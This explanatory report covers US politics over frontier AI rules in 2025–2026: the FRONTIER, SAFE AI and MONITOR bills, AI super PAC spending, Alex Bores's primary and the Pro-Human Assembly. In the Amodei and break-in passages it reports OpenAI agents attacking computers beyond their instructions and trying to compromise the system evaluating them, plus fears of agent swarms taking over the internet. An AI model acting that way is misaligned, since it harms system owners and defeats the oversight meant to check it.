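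*What They're Saying*, a collection of praise released by Trahan's office, includes AI safety groups and a technology-friendly think tank among the bill's supporters, but no unions. That is consistent with the bill's contents, which offered audits to people worried about catastrophe and left consumer groups' laws alone but did nothing new for workers. The alliance against pre-emption had stayed united while it had one sweeping proposal to oppose, and some of its members could leave once they had what they wanted.

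### Where the growth-minded think tanks stood

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology-friendly group that co-hosted the Abundance 2025 conference, supported FRONTIER. Samuel Hammond, FAI's AI policy director, praised it as light-touch regulation that would give a few leading companies a single federal standard and leave everyone else alone.

Daniel King, a research fellow at FAI, made a longer case for the bill. He likes that it leaves technical standards to competing outside experts, since standards written into law would soon be out of date. He wants it to be stricter in two ways. A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as "very large", so one that spent $10 billion before selling anything would escape the full review. The government could also raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if better methods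 allowed dangerous models to be trained with less computing power.

On these points King sounds much like an AI safety campaigner, but he differs from the campaigners over pre-empting state laws. He considered even the June draft's pre-emption "measured", while Bullock thought its harm outweighed everything else in the draft. So FAI backed the same bill as the safety groups but wanted more pre-emption than they did.

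The Abundance Institute argued for the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. Despite its name, it does not represent the abundance movement's housing campaigners or Democratic politicians. The nonprofit was founded in Utah in 2024, the year before Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published *Abundance*. It works to keep regulation from slowing new technologies, which puts it close to the libertarian strand that Steven Teles calls "Dynamism". Scott Peters, a California Democrat who has long worked on faster permits, sponsored FRONTIER because he wanted federal safety rules as well as a single standard.

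The Institute for Progress has an AI team, but its position is harder to determine. It appears in neither the Senate Democrats' collection of statements against the 2025 compromise nor Trahan's list of praise for FRONTIER. Both lists are selective, so its absence is only weak evidence that it stayed out of the fight.

### A federal floor after the midterms

The November elections weakened the case for compromise on pre-emption. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal "floor". If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would survive under a floor but not under a "ceiling".

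That same day, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. The AI safety network Public First had supported Maloy in the election. In a statement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), Maloy said the bill left room for Utah to write its own safeguards. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. Regulators could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new capabilities. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of AI.

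On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing that Jason Crawford and other progress advocates oppose. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither of these bills, nor the revised FRONTIER, would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

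A federal floor solves much less of the problem for technology companies, because they would still face different state rules above it. CCIA estimates that full pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Under a floor, courts or officials would also have to decide which of two different rules is more protective.

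The new Democratic majority can't pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats would need four Republicans to reach that number. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes his preference for "self-policing" under a voluntary accord he signed with company leaders in September. Obernolte, potentially the most useful Republican ally, had not joined the revised FRONTIER by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him.

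### Why David Sacks attacked effective altruists

Sacks repeatedly criticized effective altruists and AI safety advocates during the first part of this fight. In October 2025, for example, he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it, and blamed it for much of the states' rush to regulate. Effective altruists and AI safety advocates are an odd choice of main enemy for a technology investor, because they mostly like technology, unlike many of the populists.

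In late 2025, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, attributed this to coalition politics. He argued that no Republican lawmakers were effective altruists or AI safety advocates, so Sacks risked nothing politically by attacking those groups. Had he been as dismissive about jobs or children's mental health, he would have started a fight with powerful Republicans whose voters care about both. Leicht also mentioned old quarrels within Silicon Valley and mistakes by the safety movement.

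Cruz's behavior in July 2025 fits this explanation well. When his compromise collapsed, he blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but not the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him.

But none of the people Cruz blamed was an effective altruist. Few Republican senators support teachers' unions or progressive groups either, and those groups are more hostile to the AI industry than effective altruists are. Leicht can explain why Sacks avoided attacking Hawley, but not why Sacks attacked effective altruists rather than the other safe targets. A simpler explanation is that AI safety groups were writing the bills that applied to the leading AI companies, and had rich donors to pay for the campaigns.

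The administration also fought Republicans over policy. It opposed Fiefia's bill in Utah and issued the December order over populist objections. Leicht could reply that he was explaining public insults, while the White House objected to the Utah bill in a letter to a legislative leader. Fiefia, as a state legislator, also had far less power over Sacks than a senator does.

Leicht's claim that the Republican Party had no AI safety senators was already a little too strong. In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to federal testing. Leicht knew of the bill but considered such proposals self-promotion with little chance of passing. By the end of 2026, several House Republicans had sponsored bills about catastrophic risk, so under his theory attacking AI safety should have become politically riskier.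 Bullock reports that administration officials became less dismissive in 2026, but he dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. The announcement could have changed their minds even if the politics had stayed the same.

Leicht wanted AI safety advocates and the tech right to make a deal that combined federal pre-emption with frontier safety rules. The original FRONTIER Act came close to that deal, and he called it a good bill. Supporters of pre-emption are now being offered less than they were in July.

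### The main frontier AI bills

On the day he introduced FRONTIER, Lieu also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. SB 53 has the same gap. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, says he would reject any bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

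The table leaves out narrower bills and the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September.

| Bill | Date | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing of advanced models before release |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | June 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans and audits; three-year freeze on state laws about AI development |
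| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Houchin (R), Trahan (D), Peters (D), Subramanyam (D) | Outside review of the largest developers; blocks new state duties in three areas |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Reps. Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies must be able to shut systems down; government may order it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised summary) | November 2026 | Rep. Trahan (D) | Outside review; stronger state laws stand |
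| SAFE AI Act (draft) | November 2026 | Reps. Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators, liability and possible limits on capability growth; stronger state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Sen. Schiff (D) | Approval before release; stronger state laws stand |

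## New York's RAISE Act, Alex Bores and the rival AI super PACs

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote a state AI safety law and then ran for Congress, much as Scott Wiener did in California, but unlike Wiener, he lost. His June 2026 primary was the most expensive fight between two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network wants light federal rules that override state laws, and the other wants stricter rules. People who made money from AI funded much of the spending on both sides. The candidates each network chose provide a rough test of whether the Democrats the AI industry supports are the same ones who support the abundance movement.

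### What the RAISE Act requires

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Their version would have prevented companies from releasing unsafe models, and it would have covered developers based on their computing costs rather than their revenue. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explains that this distinction mattered because many AI developers attract billions of dollars from investors while earning little, and Chinese companies generally have lower revenue too.

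Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a rewrite copied almost word for word from SB 53, the weaker law California had just enacted. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The sponsors refused at first, then won back several provisions. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to match the deal. She signed the amendments in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*).

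The final law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as SB 53. They must write detailed safety plans for handling severe risks. They have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, or one they reasonably believe has happened, while SB 53 allows 15 days and requires a report only after an incident has occurred. New York is also creating an office to oversee AI, with broader authority than California's officials have. But companies may release unsafe models as long as their safety plans include a warning. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, less than the legislature wanted. It also notes that people who are harmed can't sue under the law.

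Gounardes called the RAISE Act the strongest AI safety law in the country, though in December 2025 the only other one was California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

### The donors on each side

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, was the first big AI super PAC. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave it $25 million. Other donors include the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

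Its strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, punished opponents and rewarded supporters in both parties in 2024. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, partly as a warning to other politicians, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action a few months later as a counterweight. Its affiliates include Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Public First Action defends state AI laws and opposes any federal freeze on them without adequate federal safeguards.

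Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from using either gift to influence an election, although many people had expected the first to pay for campaign ads. The restriction may have had little practical effect, because Anthropic's money can cover policy work and public education, freeing other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which passes employees' voluntary donations to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

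Anthropic has probably supplied less than half of Public First Action's money, although Scripps News' figures in September implied that it had supplied half. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had already raised more than $80 million by June 30. Anthropic's July gift would have taken the total above $100 million, bringing its share below 40 percent.

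By early November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* repeats CNBC's breakdown of the spending in federal filings to October 20. Leading the Future, the industry's main network, had spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million on the general election. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent more in total, with $32.1 million in primaries and $6.9 million on the general election.

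NDTV Profit gives higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by the group's own count, more than $63 million for Public First. Part of the difference is probably spending on state races, which isn't included in totals for federal candidates. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida.

### Why Bores lost

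New York's 12th congressional district, NY-12, covers Manhattan from roughly 14th Street to 110th Street. It is so Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary has in effect won the seat. Bores, who has a graduate degree in computer science, put AI at the center of his campaign. He wanted independent safety tests for the most capable models and government contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and shares in the leading AI companies to compensate people who lose work to the technology.

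Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, the only candidate it opposed. The group said it supported AI regulation but thought Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). AI safety super PACs spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Over $13 million of this came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, though later counts put its spending at about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive who has invested in Anthropic, provided $3.3 million through his own group. Another $2.5 million came from DREAM NYC, a group backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety. This was the money most clearly connected to effective altruism, and it made up about an eighth of the AI groups' spending for Bores.

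The ads against Bores mostly attacked him for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees and getting help from rival super PACs, rather than for his views on AI policy. Palantir's work on immigration enforcement made his time there awkward in a Manhattan Democratic primary, and Bores says he left during Trump's first term because of that work. Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was helping to fund the network that ran the ads.

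In February, Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarizes political news, found that both networks' ads in Texas, North Carolina and New York also rarely mentioned AI and focused on issues such as immigration and health care. Voters cared more about those issues, so attacks based on them were more effective.

Transformer's account of the attacks on Bores doesn't mention effective altruism, although the donors behind DREAM NYC gave his opponents an opening to bring it up. David Sacks had attacked the movement in Washington, but Palantir was presumably a better target in a Democratic primary.

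Housing and growth don't seem to have divided the leading candidates. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* reduced each campaign to one priority. Bores wanted to rein in AI companies, and Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, wanted to restore confidence in the Democratic Party. Of two better-known candidates, George Conway wanted to impeach Trump and Jack Schlossberg wanted to make the party cool again. Bores's tax plan assumes that AI will create a great deal of wealth to share, but that doesn't show how he would vote on apartments or power lines. His race is therefore evidence about AI safety as a campaign issue, but only weak evidence about Wiener's combination of housing and AI safety.

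Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to about 35 for Bores. Leading the Future's role is hard to establish because Bores was always the underdog. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had been Hochul's director of policy. Both endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's totaled about $18 million, nearly as much as the AI safety groups spent for Bores, so Bores didn't have the two-to-one advantage that the AI spending alone suggests.

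His prospects also improved after the attacks began. On Kalshi, a prediction market, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent in November to 31 percent on the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in independent polling in April. In May polls he was at most four points behind, and ahead in some, and he lost by about four. If the attack ads had been decisive, his position should have worsened as the money arrived. They could still have cost him votes, since supportive ads and favorable national coverage in the same months may have hidden the damage. But much of the money for Bores was spent late, and he finished no better than the May polls suggested.

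Both leading candidates wanted to regulate AI, so the issue gave voters little reason to prefer one over the other. Like Bores, Lasher campaigned on AI safety, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". The simplest explanation for Lasher's win is that he had stronger local backing.

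Leading the Future may have lost more than it gained in the race. Afterward, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores.

### Testing the link with abundance Democrats

Critics on the left suspect that the abundance movement serves the AI industry. If this is true of the movement's elected Democrats, Think Big should have favored members of the Build America Caucus, a House group that promotes abundance policies such as faster permits and more housing.

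Think Big spent money in 15 Democratic primaries, according to The New Republic. It opposed Bores in one and supported a candidate in each of the other 14. Five of those candidates (Melissa Bean, Jesse Jackson Jr., Dan Koh, Ben McAdams and Jeremy Moss) were not sitting House members, so they couldn't belong to the Build America Caucus. The other nine were Yvette Clarke, Valerie Hoyle, Robert Menendez, Joseph Morelle, Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta, Greg Stanton, Marilyn Strickland and Ritchie Torres. Of these, only Torres is among the February 2026 members listed in an encyclopedia article, *Build America Caucus*.

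Think Big also endorsed nine House Democrats without spending money on them, and one of them, Sam Liccardo of San Jose, belongs to the caucus.

| Group | Sitting House Democrats | In the caucus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All House Democrats | 213 | 22 | 10.3% |
| Think Big spent money to support | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Think Big endorsed only | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Public First's affiliates supported | 1 | 0 | 0% |

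If Think Big had ignored caucus membership when it chose these 18 Democrats, the expected number of members would be 1.9, and the actual number is two. The sample is too small to rule out a mild preference for members. If each choice had a 20 percent chance of being a member, about twice the normal rate, Think Big would still end up with two or fewer about 27 percent of the time. The result is stronger evidence against a strong preference, because if the chance were 40 percent, two or fewer would come up less than 1 percent of the time.

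The test has other weaknesses. Many Democrats support new housing without joining a caucus. Several of the caucus's Democrats also hold competitive seats, and Think Big might avoid them even if it liked their policies, because an industry that wants reliable winners has less reason to spend there. But the result is evidence against the idea that the AI industry funds the same Democrats the abundance movement supports.

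The comparison is almost useless for Public First. Only one of the Democrats The New Republic names as beneficiaries, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, was in the House, and she isn't in the caucus. Most of the others, including Wiener and Bores, were trying to enter Congress. Wiener will be eligible to join the caucus in January 2027, and his housing record would make him an obvious recruit.

Public First's clearest link to the caucus is Celeste Maloy of Utah, the caucus's Republican co-chair, who wants to leave room for stronger state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, another member, proposed freezing some state AI laws for three years, so the members' agreement about permits evidently doesn't extend to AI.

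### The November results

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported (85 percent) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Of the 17 candidates Public First supported, 10 (59 percent) won. These win rates show very little about which network was more effective.

Leading the Future spent heavily on candidates in safe seats. A group that supported 40 incumbents, each with a 98 percent chance of winning, would expect about 39 of them to win even if its ads had no effect. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million in primaries, 42 percent of it supporting or opposing Bores.

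Win counts also don't reflect how much each race cost. In White's *Election results*, which combines cryptocurrency and AI money, super PACs got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side, because the losses tended to be expensive.

Leading the Future did badly in the risky races it entered in November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 supporting two Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost.

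Republicans backed by Public First also struggled. In Florida's 25th district, Defending Our Values spent about $1.6 million in the Republican primary to help Scott Singer, partly by attacking one of his rivals. Singer then lost in November to Moskowitz, whom Think Big had supported with $310,000 in the Democratic primary. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so it would be a mistake to count the result as a win for lighter AI rules.

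If money mattered in any race, it was probably Foushee's. She narrowly won her March primary against a more progressive candidate, Nida Allam, and the more than $1.6 million that a Public First committee spent to help her may have made the difference. But Allam's backers don't necessarily want weaker AI rules, so it isn't clear that the result changed a vote on AI.

Some winners have already disappointed their sponsors. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Even Fairshake's example is a weaker warning now, since Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in November after campaigning on unease about data centers (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

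But the industry needs only a few sympathetic senators, not a majority, to keep a bill short of 60 votes or demand changes to it. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left after the election.

### AI money on both sides

Campaign-finance reformers object to both networks. Before the midterms, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit. The center argues that a tiny group with a stake in AI regulation is drowning out everyone else. It wants fuller disclosure and stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates. Above all, it wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit.

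Both sides have disclosure problems. Donors to Public First Action can remain anonymous, which Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes. The article also points out that Brockman and his wife give to Leading the Future as individuals, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms. Because Perplexity is a government contractor, it cannot legally spend on elections, but a technically separate company, Perplex AI, gave Leading the Future $100,000.

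Colin McGlynn would prefer to have some of this money support regulation as long as the Supreme Court allows such spending. That is reasonable for someone who wants AI rules soon, since giving up the pro-regulation network would leave the other unopposed. But his position doesn't address the Campaign Legal Center's complaint that companies are still choosing which kinds of regulation get funded.

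Anthropic's interests don't always match the public's. Besides safety rules, it wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against rivals that copy its models, both of which would help it commercially. But its policy framework would also let governments slow or block the release of dangerous models, including its own. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act could show how strongly Anthropic and the candidates its allies helped elect will support an approval rule that might delay Anthropic's products.

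## The Pro-Human Assembly: Sanders, Bannon and the alarm of September 2026

On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other in Washington, and both wanted the government to restrain the AI companies. Their host, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is an AI safety nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. FLI had been courting populists of both parties for about a year, and a summer of bad news from the leading AI laboratories had given them a larger audience. Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies' power but wanted nearly opposite policies toward China. By December, the shared alarm had led to some bipartisan bills but no law.

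### How AI risk reached the populists

National conservatives, who want the government to defend nation, faith and family, turned against the AI industry early. At their conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley attacked the industry on behalf of workers and condemned the "transhumanist" hope of using technology to go beyond human nature. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist with long ties to effective altruism, spoke there about the danger that AI could cause human extinction.

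Some effective altruists doubted that these conservative allies would help much. These conservatives mostly wanted to restrict the use of AI in particular settings, which does little to stop a company from building a dangerous model. They also seemed to have less influence in the Republican coalition than the technology investors did. Such allies can decide a single fight, such as the one over blocking state laws, without helping much afterward.

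In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its signers came from both the left and the right. Those listed in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.) In a poll that accompanied the statement, 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted confirmation first that it could be made safe and controllable.

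The religious objection to AI would apply even if AI posed no risk of human extinction. In The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, argues that God gave people dominion over the planet, so technology should be a tool for people and never the reverse. Someone who believes this could object even to a superintelligence that never hurt anyone, because it would take over work and decisions that belong to humans.

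Sanders was unusual on the left in taking AI seriously. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes left-wing magazines such as The Nation and N+1 dismissing chatbots as machines that merely predict the next word. A reader who believed this could still resent the owners of AI companies but would have little reason to fear the technology. Sanders also focused on the owners at first. He said the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it" at a November 2025 event with Geoffrey Hinton, covered in The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025).

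In February 2026 Sanders went to Berkeley to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book that superintelligence would kill everyone. By September he was warning that AI could escape human control. The meeting may have changed his emphasis, though he had already heard from Hinton.

Some conservatives noticed how much they had in common with Sanders. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI, America had better pay*, a conservative who had spent years fighting him on health care and climate policy agreed with almost everything in a newspaper article Sanders had written about AI. He expected them to disagree about remedies, because he was reluctant to call for any new regulation.

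FLI brought the two sides together at a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 political, labor and religious leaders attended, and they reportedly didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report in The Verge, FLI deliberately kept the industry out. Technology executives had attended its best-known earlier conference, in 2017.

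The meeting led to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Groups can agree on principles more easily than on bills. For example, a signer can accept the declaration's call for independent safety standards without deciding who sets them or what happens to a company that fails them. The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters and found that more than eight in ten favored human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the poll shows which statement they preferred but not what they would give up for it.

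### From the break-in to the "hoax"

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Anthropic had made a similar appeal in June, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

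Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its technology. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His warning was about where the race was heading and what his colleagues said in private.

One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men said current models could not do this. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. It is harder to judge whether those beliefs are correct, because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

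Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, gives Amodei's two reasons. First, AI models were starting to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system evaluating them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

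He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and a wider global agreement might set a "speed limit" on how quickly AI improves itself, but he did not propose to stop training models. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers for the coordination, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for the waivers.

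Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared such appeals to AT&T's 1913 request for regulation, which brought the company a long monopoly.

Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown researcher who wants mandatory safety tests, had a different objection. He told The National that careless product and test design had caused the recent incidents, and that a general slowdown would make sense only if gains in AI capability had caused them. He is probably right about the immediate cause, but Amodei feared that the same carelessness would do far more damage with a stronger model.

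Trump replied on September 14 in a post that NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive, saying the next day that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own.

### The Assembly

Nearly 300 people attended the Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized it and lists it among its own projects, so FLI presumably paid most of the cost. NPR and Axios mention no other sponsor. Much of FLI's wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the techno-optimist who coined "d/acc".

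The members of Congress on stage included Sanders, Roy and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt also came, as did clergy of several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The advance program also listed Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Archbishop of San Francisco and the heads of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026).

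Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development. He also told AI executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who want strict rules. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted the president to act alone. He said "We're not doomers," then demanded that the United States cut China off from American chips and expel Chinese nationals from AI laboratories. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the speakers largely agreed on the need for safeguards but not on what they should be.

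Their positions on China are partly compatible. If America slowed its AI development, China would be less of a threat with fewer advanced chips, and Anthropic also wants tighter export controls. But a treaty needs Xi's cooperation, and expelling Chinese researchers is unlikely to secure it.

AI safety advocates were central to the Assembly. They shared the stage, and FLI is one of the older AI safety groups. Neither NPR nor Axios names a speaker from an effective altruist organization, or any abundance writer or organizer. Reporters tend to name only the most famous people at an event, so some effective altruists or abundance advocates may have attended, but none had a prominent role.

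### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar had announced in early September that they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Their proposal went well beyond the 2025 statement that Bannon signed, which would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren also backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly.

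An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times calls the bill's target "vaguely defined". This is a serious problem because a company has to know before it trains a model whether the result will be legal, and nobody can tell from a plan whether a model will turn out smarter than humans. Lawmakers could use a computing-power threshold, as California's SB 53 does, but a low one would ban ordinary products along with dangerous ones, and a high one might miss a superintelligence trained with more efficient methods.

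At the end of the month, Trump issued an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. Federal officials now use nearly the same term for all AI that Sanders uses for the kind he wants to ban.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee receive the reports.

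OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, and their new promise is much weaker. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, and that the text leaves open the possibility of making them law later.

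Sanders didn't get his treaty. During Xi's visit the two governments agreed only on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump said he hadn't wanted even that because the United States was ahead.

| | AI development | Who should act | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Pause advanced AI; ban superintelligence permanently | Congress, and the president by treaty | Agree on a joint pause |
| Bannon | Tougher restrictions | The president, by executive action | Cut off chips, technology and researchers |
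| Amodei | Slower gains in capability, with training continuing | Companies first, with help from governments | Include it in a later global agreement |
| Trump | No slowdown | Companies, voluntarily | Stay ahead |

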